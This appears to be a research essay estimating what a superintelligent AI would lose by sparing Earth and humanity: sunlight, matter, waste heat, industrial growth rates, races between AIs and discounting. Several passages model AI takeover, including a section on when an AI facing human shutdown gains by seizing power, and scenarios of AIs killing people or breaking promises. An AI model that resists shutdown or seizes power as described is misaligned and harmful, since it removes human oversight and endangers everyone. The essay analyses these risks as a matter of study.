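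Even people's minimum needs are large compared with present industry. Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, equal to nearly a quarter of the world's electricity generation. Farming takes up about a third of all land. Even if everyone lived at the density of Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, humanity would need about 4% of the world's land, and rearranging farms and cities that way would take years.

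People can't expect to get more from a settlement than the AI would lose in a fight. If the AI could kill everyone at little loss to itself, for instance with an engineered disease, it would have little reason to give up a third of the land to avoid a fight. It could offer to compensate people later, when it is far richer. But people need to eat in the meantime, and as the AI grows, it has less to fear from breaking its promise.

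A related argument is that people would slow down the AI's thinking as well as its industry. The AI could plan more simply if it ignored humans, and working out how much sunlight to leave for them might take more effort than the sunlight is worth. The first point is reasonable, at least early on, but the second is hard to believe. The light reaching Earth carries nearly ten thousand times as much power as human civilisation uses, which is more than any plausible amount of deliberation would need.

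Giving up a lot early on would delay a patient AI without rivals only briefly. If the AI leaves people half of everything it could have seized, it starts at half the size and stays one doubling behind. If it doubles every month, it runs a month late and loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. This is a serious loss only for an AI with a strong reason to avoid a month's delay, such as a rival or a preference for getting what it wants soon.

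### A month behind a rival

When two equal AIs are doubling their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If both then grow at the same rate, it never catches up. Their combined industry, however, is less than two weeks behind where it would have been without the pause.

| Length of the pause | Share left to the AI that pauses | What a lone AI would lose by the same pause |
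|---|---|---|
| One day | 49.4% | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| One week | 46% | 1 part in 260 billion |
| One month | 33% | 1 part in 60 billion |
| Three months | 11% | 1 part in 20 billion |
| One year | 0.02% | 1 part in 5 billion |

This difference explains Christiano's worry about conflict between AIs. He suggested that an AI could win a much larger share of all resources by going even a couple of days faster. In this example, a two-day pause reduces the slower AI's share by only about one percentage point. His claim therefore holds only if growth is faster or a small lead can decide a contest, and either is possible. If industry doubled every day, a two-day pause would leave the slower AI with a fifth of the total, and in a war the stronger side might take everything.

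In a race like this, an AI would have to care about people much more to protect them. Redwood Research gives about a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive to keep humans alive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of its resources, and thinks this would probably overcome most of the reasons why weaker motives fail. But with a doubling time of a month, a motive worth exactly a thousandth would justify a pause of about two hours, and one worth a billionth would justify less than a hundredth of a second. Greenblatt has acknowledged that in an all-out race, an AI that cared about people at the level of a millionth or a billionth might be unable to spare the resources to shelter them before the oceans boiled.

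The example assumes that the AI with more industry gets more of the universe. If the AIs had already divided up the stars and could defend their borders, the slower one would still fill its own territory, just a month later.

### Selection against AIs that pay

When there are many AIs, those that give up growth to protect people become a shrinking share of the total. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) discusses a version of this worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AIs can copy themselves so quickly that they may end up in Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its members have barely enough to survive. Under that pressure, they could lose any value that doesn't help them compete.

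The strength of the pressure depends on how much growth an AI gives up. In the time its rival doubles 100 times, an AI that always gives up 1% of its growth doubles 99 times and ends up half as large. Giving up 10% leaves it about a thousandth as large, while giving up a millionth leaves it behind by less than one part in ten thousand. This supports Christiano's claim that selection hardly affects very weak kindness. But people need a fixed amount of food, land and power, and early on that amount is far more than a millionth of what the AI has. A very weak motive can survive the competition because the AI doesn't act on it while doing so would slow its growth substantially.

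An AI that cared about people might therefore behave like a ruthless one until the competition was over and act on its values afterwards. Carlsmith (2025) discusses this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Christiano. An AI with good values can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, and differ only in how it eventually uses them. It can also protect its values while it waits, because software can be copied exactly and the copies checked against one another.

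This works for goals that can wait, but people who die during the race can't benefit from the AI's kindness afterwards. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as one way good values might be at a disadvantage. An AI could avoid this disadvantage by scanning people's brains early and running the scans later. Competition would then push even a caring AI towards a form of survival that many people would regard as death.

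Historically, people who wait to be kind until their victory is secure have a poor record. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* gives the example of the United States, which took land from Native Americans as it spread across the continent. Once it controlled the territory from coast to coast, it gave some land back, though not particularly good land.

In that essay's scenario, the worst danger comes later, after a gentle start. The first powerful AIs are fairly kind and agree to protect Earth, and the Solar System has enough unclaimed matter for everyone to keep growing. When the unclaimed matter runs out, the AIs that grab the most have the most descendants, and the essay's guess is that most biological humans die out 10 to 80 years after the AI transition. Deaths at that stage would more likely happen because the AIs still in power had no wish to protect Earth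 than because protecting it took too many resources. Earth's sunlight would by then be less than a billionth of the Sun's captured output, so an AI that wanted to protect Earth would hardly be weakened by doing so.

### Sharing the burden

The two AIs in the example could avoid the problem by both stopping for a month. Each would keep its half and lose only one part in 60 billion. Or one could do all the work of protecting people and the other could compensate it afterward. If the AI that did the work ended up with a third of the industry and the other with two thirds, a transfer of a sixth of the total would make them equal again.

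If both AIs care about people even slightly, both should prefer such an agreement to a race that kills everyone. Carlsmith is optimistic that competitors can agree to avoid many contests of this kind, since the contests leave every competitor worse off than necessary and nobody wants the waste. His other examples include arms races and a rush to settle space that uses up much of what the settlers hoped to gain.

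An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason of its own to stop, but it would lose so little by stopping that a rival AI that cares about people could compensate it for doing so. The compensation needed depends on what the caring AI would do without a deal. If it would pause regardless, the indifferent AI could refuse the deal and end up with two thirds of the industry. If it would pause only when the indifferent AI did, the indifferent AI would gain nothing by refusing, and compensation slightly above one part in 60 billion should be enough. An AI that cares less about people may therefore get a better deal for them, because its threat to keep racing is believable.

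Carlsmith uses the term "locust" for an AI that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser might slow down now in return for more paperclips later, but this kind of trade wouldn't work with a locust, because it values the speed itself. Carlsmith's main remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or at least to stop them from becoming powerful. He finds the amount of control this would take frightening, and isn't sure it is possible.

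Rivals also need to trust each other. If one AI secretly kept growing for a week during the pause, an even split would become 54% to 46%, so inspectors would have to catch cheating in much less time than industry takes to double. *Freeing Thucydides*, which is about leaders who rely on AIs to negotiate and perhaps enforce their agreements, acknowledges that faster change usually makes promises harder to trust. But faster change also makes the alternative to a deal worse. Each side may need only to believe that a deal is better than a pre-emptive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months.

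That gives powerful AIs a good reason to make peace with each other, but not to include humans. Two indifferent AIs could divide the Solar System peacefully and agree to use up Earth. At least one party has to want people alive and be powerful enough to influence the terms.

A superintelligence may not have long to negotiate with others. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* accepts that an agreement among superintelligences would probably solve the problem, provided that those with worthwhile values still dominate when they reach it. But even a year's delay could allow many generations of competition among AIs that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry heated the planet enough to kill everyone. His optimism seems most reasonable if a few similar AIs hold power, since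 each would have fewer others to monitor and they would have fewer differences to settle.

### An AI in a hurry

A month's delay can also be a large loss for an AI with no rivals. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the delay loses it about 0.8% of everything it values, roughly 8,000 times Greenblatt's threshold of one part in a million.

Only a very patient AI would meet that threshold. For a month's delay to reduce a gain's value by only a millionth, the AI needs a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year. At that rate, a gain nearly 58,000 years away is still worth half as much as the same gain today.

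Impatience also makes distant stars nearly worthless to the AI. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a star that takes a century to reach is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a star available now. If probes travel at almost the speed of light and every star is otherwise equally valuable, all the stars in the galaxy are worth about as much to the AI as a hundred stars it could have immediately, and other galaxies add practically nothing. Giving humanity the whole Sun would therefore take away around 1% of everything this AI values, compared with a negligible fraction for a patient AI.

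An AI can act as if it had a high discount rate without preferring early gains for their own sake. Redwood Research notes that several kinds of preference could have this effect. An insecure hold on power could have it too. If an AI thought it had a 1% chance of losing power each month, it would expect about an 11% chance of losing it within a year, which would give it a good reason to value later gains less.

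*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models when a self-interested AI that humans might shut down would seize power instead of cooperating. The model can be used to examine Greenblatt's reply that impatience makes a takeover less likely.

A simple example shows how much an AI's patience affects its incentive to seize power. Suppose an AI gets one unit of value each month, humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down each month, and seizing power would remove that risk. If it values each month's unit 99% as much as the previous month's, seizing power gains it about 50 units, before subtracting whatever it loses in the fight. If it values each month's unit only half as much as the previous month's, it gains about 0.02 units and has little reason to seize power.

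The AI that gains 50 units has a discount rate of about 12% a year. An AI can therefore be far too impatient to spare people out of weak concern, yet patient enough to want to take over. Greenblatt's reply is convincing for an AI that cares mainly about the next few weeks or months, but much less so for one that discounts the future at 10% a year, because even a three-year takeover would leave the prize with three quarters of its value.

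Impatience does improve the prospects for a deal made before a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar argument about AIs with diminishing returns, which value each extra unit of resources less than the last. If a takeover has an even chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing, an AI that values every unit equally would want about half the universe in exchange for not trying, while one with diminishing returns might accept much less. A very impatient AI could also accept a modest offer, because most of the universe is too far away to interest it. Humans could offer it some of the computers, energy and materials they already control, which are the same resources it would give up by sparing them.

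Such a deal requires humans to make an offer while they still have resources to withhold, and the AI has to believe they will keep their word. After a takeover, the AI can take those resources without giving anything in return, and it still loses 0.8% of everything it values for each month it waits.

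## How much sunlight and matter an intact Earth takes

The AI's losses of sunlight and matter are the easiest to calculate because they depend on well-measured sizes, distances and masses. The usual figure for sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, is correct but counts only the light that lands on Earth. A swarm of collectors with a simple hole in it would let through thousands of times more. The swarm would also overheat the planet unless the AI controlled where the waste heat went.

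### Earth's share of the light

Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled as far as Earth, it covers an imaginary sphere whose radius *d* is 149.6 million kilometres. Earth, with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of that sphere. The disc has an area of π*R*² and the sphere has an area of 4π*d*², so Earth's share of the light is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

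The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth gets about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 174,000 terawatts. Yudkowsky took his figure for the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth from OpenAI's o1, and a footnote in MIRI's copy of his essay contains only a rough check of its size. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, used the exact formula for the area of a patch on a sphere and got almost the same answer.

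The commenter added that the Sun isn't a point. Its width greatly affects the hole that a swarm would need, though not how much light lands on Earth.

### A hole wide enough to show the whole Sun

The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of its face sends light to Earth. This light therefore fills a tapering beam that is 1.4 million kilometres wide at the Sun and 12,700 kilometres wide at Earth. To leave daylight as it is, the AI has to keep the whole beam clear.

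Mercury orbits at about 57.9 million kilometres from the Sun, or 38.7% of the way to Earth. At that distance the radius of the beam is

0.613 × 695,700 km + 0.387 × 6,371 km ≈ 429,000 km

A hole of that radius takes up 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance, so it lets out the same fraction of the Sun's output, which is 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives. Nearly all of that light misses Earth, because light from different parts of the Sun passes through the hole at different angles.

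The amount of sunlight a swarm would lose by leaving a hole for Earth's light depends on its distance from the Sun. The swarm in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* is at ten times the Sun's radius, and its hole would have to let out 0.2% of the Sun's light. A swarm nine tenths of the way from the Sun to Earth would lose less than one part in ten million.

An AI with a swarm at Mercury's distance could recover most of the light that passes through the swarm's hole but misses Earth. It would add a ring of collectors nearer Earth, where the beam that reaches the planet is narrower. One suitable place is about 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object keep pace with the planet. The light from the hole has spread by then into a patch about 4.4 million kilometres across. With a ring that wide, with a 27,000-kilometre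 opening, the AI would catch all but two parts in a billion of the Sun's output.

The ring would need only 1/2,800 of the main swarm's area, but each square metre would collect about 1/25 as much sunlight as one at Mercury's distance, so the AI would probably build it late. The AI would also have to steer the outer parts constantly, since only the centre keeps pace with Earth naturally. The Moon would go dark because the opening is too narrow to let sunlight reach it.

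### A hole that follows Earth

Earth circles the Sun once a year, so the hole has to move too. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay from a series on wild animal suffering, compares two ways to do this. The AI could leave a permanent belt empty all the way around the Sun, or it could move each collector aside whenever it was about to block Earth's light. The essay puts the loss of sunlight at 4 parts in 100,000 for the belt and 5 parts in ten billion for moving the collectors.

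Both figures treat the Sun as a point, which would require a belt only about 4,900 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance. A narrow belt covers a share of a sphere equal to half the belt's width divided by the sphere's radius, which gives the essay's 4 parts in 100,000. For the Sun's whole disc to be visible from Earth, the belt has to be 860,000 kilometres wide, and the loss rises to 0.7%. With dodging, the loss is the 1.4 parts in 100,000 that escape through the hole, unless the AI adds a ring nearer Earth.

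A collector circling the Sun at Mercury's distance also can't stay out of the belt, because it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every lap. Light pressure could hold a collector permanently above or below the plane, but only if the collector were a mirror weighing less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design are far too heavy for this, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

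A collector on a typical orbit at Mercury's distance would drift into the hole about once every 30 years and take about four hours to cross it. It could let the light past without changing course by turning edge-on to the Sun.

| Arrangement | Share of the Sun's output lost | Extra time to collect six hours' output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI catches all the light that misses Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 millionths of a second |
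| Moving hole at Mercury's distance, with a ring near Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 millionths of a second |
| Moving hole at Mercury's distance, without a ring | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 seconds |
| Permanently empty belt at Mercury's distance | 0.7% | Under 3 minutes |

Even the wasteful belt would hardly delay the launches that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, which need six hours of the Sun's output. It would matter more to an AI that mainly wanted to use the Sun's energy within the solar system, because it would lose 0.7% of that energy for as long as the Sun shone.

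*Welfare biology and AI* adds that keeping the hole open takes upkeep. Collectors that failed and drifted would slowly dim the Sun, so an AI that lost interest in Earth could darken the planet just by neglecting repairs.

### Would Earth freeze?

Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere will freeze over once an AI encloses the Sun or tears it apart. *Welfare biology and AI* similarly predicts that a swarm with no hole would cause Earth's temperature to fall towards that of empty space, with the surface freezing within months and the oceans over centuries.

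If the swarm leaves the Sun in one piece, these predictions leave out what happens to the captured energy. Computers turn all the electricity they use into heat, and most other machines eventually do too. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a swarm using its energy on the spot must eventually radiate all of it away. The swarm can't store much of it, because the amounts are so large that the structure would soon get hot enough to fall apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes surveys in which astronomers look for the infrared glow that an alien swarm would give off, whatever its design.

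A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would therefore emit as much power as the Sun does now, but in infrared. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay, since he asks the AI for some sunlight "not transformed to infrared".

Earth would go dark but keep receiving heat. The outside of the swarm, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would be about 630 kelvin (360 °C), which is too cool to glow visibly. It would span 45 degrees of Earth's sky and warm the planet with infrared. The infrared photons would carry too little energy for photosynthesis, so plants would die, along with nearly everything that eats them.

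The temperature is harder to predict. A plain dark ball at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 5 °C, whether its energy arrives as sunlight or infrared. The real Earth averages about 15 °C because greenhouse gases warm it more than clouds and ice cool it. Under a swarm, clouds would reflect less of the incoming energy, but the air would absorb much of it before it reached the ground, which would weaken the greenhouse effect. The average might well be near the freezing point of water.

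A swarm closer to the Sun would be hotter and give off some visible light. At ten times the Sun's radius, it would be about 1,800 kelvin and glow close to the colour of a candle flame. Daylight would be dim and orange, with about a hundredth of its present visible energy, too little for most crops.

Earth would freeze hard only if a large part of the energy went somewhere else. *Welfare biology and AI* reports that Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful work and give off the rest as waste heat. If that useful third left the Solar System permanently, for instance as laser beams pushing spacecraft, Earth would get two thirds of its present energy. Earth, modelled as a plain dark ball, would then cool to −22 °C, which is cold enough to freeze the surface but still about 250 degrees above the temperature of space. Launching the probes takes too little energy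 to cool Earth for long, so the AI would need another reason to keep exporting energy.

If no outside heat reached Earth, warmth from the planet's interior would keep the surface at about −240 °C, and the air would freeze. Soares is right that people would die if the AI enclosed the Sun and did nothing to help them, but with most kinds of swarm they would die from darkness rather than cold.

### Sunlight and the swarm's heat together

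A hole in an inner swarm would instead make Earth too hot. As another LessWrong commenter pointed out, Earth would get its usual sunlight through the hole plus a similar amount of infrared from the collectors around the hole. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy received, so doubling the energy would warm the dark ball from 278 to 331 kelvin, or from 5 to 58 °C. The real Earth would probably warm even more, since it reflects about 30% of sunlight but absorbs nearly all infrared.

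The commenter suggested pointing the swarm's infrared away from Earth or putting a shield in front of the planet. The ring near Earth could serve as the shield, because it is wide enough to hide the entire swarm and would still let sunlight through its opening. To keep the ring's own heat from reaching Earth, the side facing the planet would need layers of reflective foil like those that keep the James Webb Space Telescope cold. These measures would require some extra material and steering but would take no more sunlight from the AI.

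A swarm outside Earth's orbit wouldn't need a hole, because sunlight would pass Earth before it reached the collectors. Building that far out would also keep the collectors cooler, which helps solar cells and, in principle, computers work better. A complete sphere at Earth's distance would run at 394 kelvin (121 °C). To run at 255 kelvin (about −18 °C), the collectors would need the same total radiating area as a sphere with a radius 2.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) says that a sphere at Earth's distance would be enough, but the standard law of thermal radiation gives nearly six times that area.

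The disadvantage is that Earth would then overheat. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated the effect of a sphere of solar panels. He found that a complete sphere beyond Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

A short calculation gives the same result for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit. Sunlight falls on only one side of Earth at a time, but the sphere's heat would fall on every square metre day and night. It would add four times the average sunlight, bringing the total to five times the energy Earth receives now. The fourth root of five is about 1.5, so Earth, modelled as a dark ball, would warm from 278 to 416 kelvin, a rise of 138 degrees. For larger spheres, the added heat falls with the square of the sphere's radius.

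| Where the swarm gives off its heat | Daylight on Earth | Temperature of a plain dark ball |
|---|---|---|
| No swarm | Normal | 5 °C |
| Mercury's distance, no hole | None | 5 °C |
| Mercury's distance, no hole, a third of the energy exported | None | −22 °C |
| Mercury's distance, with a hole but no heat shield | Normal | 58 °C |
| Just outside Earth's orbit | Normal | 143 °C |
| 2.13 times Earth's distance | Normal | 53 °C |
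| Jupiter's distance | Normal | 15 °C |

A complete swarm at Jupiter's distance would still warm Earth by about ten degrees unless the AI shaded the planet slightly. That much warming would be catastrophic for people and wildlife.

Peters suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The trade publication pv magazine reports that it would cover 22% of a sphere around the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than three degrees. The warming seems to stay that low only if the panels send most of their heat outwards. Panels that radiated equally from both faces would warm a dark ball at Earth's distance by five or six degrees.

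That design makes sense for people who want to keep living on Earth, but an AI that captured only 4% of the Sun's power would lose far more than one that built a full swarm and added a shield. Only an AI that takes Earth into account when designing its swarm can keep the loss of light to the minimum, a few parts in a billion or less.

### Power for people without a planet

If people live in shelters, their bodies use 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps takes much more power, because most of the energy is wasted.

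Lamps lose some of their electricity as heat, plants store only a small part of the light as chemical energy, and people can eat only part of each plant. If 1% to 2% of the electricity ended up as food, which is a reasonable guess for ordinary crops under efficient lamps, feeding one person would take 5 to 10 kilowatts, and feeding eight billion would take 40 to 80 terawatts. Civilisation today uses about 18 terawatts for everything else, and the AI could supply that too.

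| What the AI provides | Power in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that human bodies use | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Lamp-grown food | 40 to 80 | 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Lamp-grown food and today's energy use | 60 to 100 | 1.5 to 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Earth's sunlight | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Food therefore raises the power that shelters need to 50 to 100 times the 800 gigawatts, which is still less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight. An AI that made food from chemicals or microbes could probably use less power. Uploads might need even less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if software could run a mind on the same power, eight billion minds would need 0.16 terawatts.

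The AI could also leave Earth whole and light it artificially. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a LessWrong thread about a spared Earth inside a swarm, argues that an AI kind enough to leave the planet alone could probably redirect some light to it. Lamps that turned half their electricity into light could replace all of Earth's sunlight using about nine ten-billionths of the Sun's output, which is less than a moving hole in a swarm at Mercury's distance would waste.

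### Earth's share of the matter

Earth has only 0.2% of the planets' mass because Jupiter alone is 318 times as massive as Earth. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared this with the share of Earth's land that people set aside as national parks. Leaving Earth intact would set aside a smaller share, since the US national park system covers about 3.5% of the country. Another commenter objected that parks usually occupy land with little economic value, so the fair comparison is with productive land.

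Earth looks more valuable on that measure. It makes up half the mass of the rocky planets, and its metals and silicon are far easier to reach than anything deep inside Jupiter. An AI short of rock would therefore give up a lot by sparing Earth.

Whether the AI would run short of matter depends on the design of its swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's needs 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, which is half of Mercury's mass or less than 3% of Earth's. *Welfare biology and AI* suggests thinner mirrors would reduce this to about 10²¹ kilograms. Peters's partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon for panels about 0.2 millimetres thick. A complete version would need about 6 × 10²³ kilograms, a tenth of Earth's mass. Mercury couldn't supply that much, though Venus probably could if its rock is like Earth's. An AI that could make thinner panels wouldn't need either planet.

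These designs show how much material the AI would need, but not how difficult the work would be. Denain and Ho (2026) complain in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people often assume superintelligences will build Dyson swarms within a few years, but rarely work out how hard it is to build one.

An AI might also want matter for computers as well as collectors. *On Eating the Sun* argues that the most powerful possible computers are limited by the energy locked in their mass, so an advanced AI would want to turn at least half of the Sun into machines. Earth matters even less for that purpose, because the Sun has 333,000 times its mass. Sparing Earth would reduce the AI's supply of material by three millionths.

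According to the essay, this will probably happen within 10,000 years. The Sun's light couldn't power the work that fast. Lifting a kilogram off the Sun's surface and out of its gravity takes about 190 billion joules, so 10,000 years of the Sun's entire output would remove only about 0.03% of its mass. But fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases more than 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it, so an AI with good fusion reactors could use some of the hydrogen as fuel.

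Earth would then lose its natural light for good, and it would drift away if the AI moved most of the Sun's mass beyond Earth's orbit. The AI could instead keep that mass inside Earth's orbit and light the planet artificially. Fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen per second would release as much energy as Earth now gets from the Sun. Doing this for five billion years would use about two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass, or about four parts if the lamps wasted half the energy.

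### The energy needed to take Earth apart

To use all of Earth's matter, the AI would have to lift it out of the planet's gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, this takes 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For Earth, that is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or the Sun's entire output for a little under seven days. Earth's core is denser than its crust, which raises the true figure to about seven and a half days.

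| Planet | Mass compared with Earth | Energy to pull it apart, as time at the Sun's full output | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.055 | 1.3 hours | 5 million joules |
| Mars | 0.11 | 3.5 hours | 8 million joules |
| Venus | 0.82 | 4.7 days | 32 million joules |
| Earth | 1 | 6.8 days | 38 million joules |
| Jupiter | 318 | 170 years | 1.1 billion joules |

Dyson's 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, gives 800 years for Jupiter. This figure is rounded and covers both dismantling the planet and rearranging its matter, so it is reasonable that it is higher.

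Earth takes more energy per kilogram to dismantle than any other rocky planet, and about seven times as much as Mercury. An AI indifferent to Earth would therefore have some reason to begin with Mercury, Mars and the asteroids if it could reach them easily. But lifting Jupiter's gas takes about 30 times as much energy per kilogram as lifting Earth's rock. An AI with a complete swarm could dismantle Earth with a week's power, which is little energy for half the Solar System's accessible rock, so the energy required would protect Earth only briefly.

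Earth has little nuclear fuel compared with the Sun's output. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day, and that splitting all the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would release roughly the same amount again. Jupiter contains more than a million times as much deuterium as the oceans. If the AI could convert matter completely into energy, Earth would yield as much as the Sun emits in about 44 million years, but the Sun's matter would yield 333,000 times more.

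### Burning the biosphere

Earth's living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, according to the most detailed global count (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Burning all of that matter would release about 2 × 10²² joules.

The biosphere's total energy equals about a day and a half of the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, or two and a half days of the sunlight that reaches the surface. Soares's remembered figure of ten days' sunlight is several times too high for the planet as a whole. It is much closer for land alone, where the average is about eight days of surface sunlight, and too low for dense rainforest, which can hold more than a month's worth.

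The energy stored in the biosphere would be trivial for a complete swarm, but it would run present-day civilisation for 37 years, so it could be worth taking while the AI's industry was still small. Its value would drop quickly as that industry grew. Ordinary solar panels covering 1% of Earth's surface would generate as much electricity in about a year and a half as power stations could by burning every living thing on the planet.

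## How long sparing Earth would delay industrial growth

An AI that let its factories multiply on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable long before it ran out of metal or rock, even if it meant people no harm. The delay from avoiding this would depend mainly on how fast its industry could grow on Earth and in space.

### Why industry overheats the planet

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that the source of the energy matters. Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors add heat that Earth would not otherwise have to radiate, whereas solar panels and wind turbines use energy that sunlight would have turned into heat anyway.

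Suppose an AI's reactors add heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 1,740 terawatts. The energy a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth would have to warm by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7 degrees, to radiate the extra heat away. Civilisation uses about 18 terawatts today. Starting from there, the AI would reach 1,740 terawatts after roughly a hundredfold increase, which is fewer than seven doublings.

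The real warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Spread over Earth's surface, the extra heat is 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the planet by about three degrees, so the 1% level might eventually warm it by two or three. Most people could survive that, but not the warming from the next few doublings of the extra heat.

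| Doublings of energy use from today | Added heat compared with sunlight | Warming of a plain dark ball |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 10 | 11% | 7 °C |
| 12 | 42% | 26 °C |
| 13.2 | 100% | 53 °C |

The oceans would slow the warming only briefly. After 12 doublings, a year's added heat would be enough to warm the top 100 metres of the oceans by about 15 degrees. Crops would fail, and people outdoors would die because sweating could no longer cool them.

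Solar power avoids most of the added heat, although dark panels absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. But it needs a lot of land. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, so generating 1,740 terawatts would take up nearly 30% of that land. An AI that kept building panels would eventually leave people without farms.

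### How fast an AI's industry could double

The length of any delay depends on how quickly factories can make more factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated this from US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another. In his model, he replaced the human workers with robots and computers, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it used its output to build more capacity. With the production methods of 2017, the economy would double about once a year. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

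Today's economy couldn't start at that pace, because it has few robots and makes too many consumer goods. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Production methods from 2017 suit an economy in which workers are expensive and machines have to last. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder removes the offices and other facilities that only human staff need, and allows for cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also brings back some older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers but less machinery. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

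Energy supply could grow faster still with better technology. Part 4 of the series describes solar panels built to last one year instead of 25. They need so little material that, in about ten days, a complete system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could produce as much energy as was used to make it. Including the factories and transport, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. He thinks robots and computer chips might limit growth in the rest of the economy because they need longer supply chains.

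*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers it plausible that the number of robots could double in months. It adds that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under two days. This shows that physics allows very fast copying, but copying robots also requires making steel and microchips.

The most serious doubt about Binder's figures concerns chips. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that the most advanced chip factories take so long to build that they could limit everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build more chip factories to make up for the wait, but he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the problem in detail. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, cautioned that Binder's work shows such growth is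 possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

Protecting the climate could slow the AI down. Binder estimates that, with today's technology, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Three doublings would then take about six years instead of three. The AI could avoid this delay if it could make the short-lived panels, because they would let its energy supply grow faster than fossil fuels would.

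### The delay from a smaller start

Suppose an AI's industry doubles in a time *T*. If it has to start again from a base *k* times smaller, it needs enough extra doublings to make up the difference, so the delay is

*T* × log₂(*k*)

If industry doubles every six months, the middle of Binder's range, an AI that stops expanding on Earth and continues with a space industry a thousandth as large would need about ten doublings to catch up (2¹⁰ = 1,024), a delay of five years. Starting from a millionth of the size would only double the delay to ten years.

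| Size of the new base | Doublings needed | Delay if industry doubles yearly | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 1 month |
| One tenth | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| One thousandth | 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months |
| One millionth | 20 | 20 years | 10 years | 20 months |

The rule assumes that the smaller base can grow without help and at the same speed. A lunar factory that imports its chips from Earth can grow only as fast as the chips arrive.

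### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out in 2013 how a builder could start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and end with a complete Dyson swarm. The panels power machines that launch rock into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more rock.

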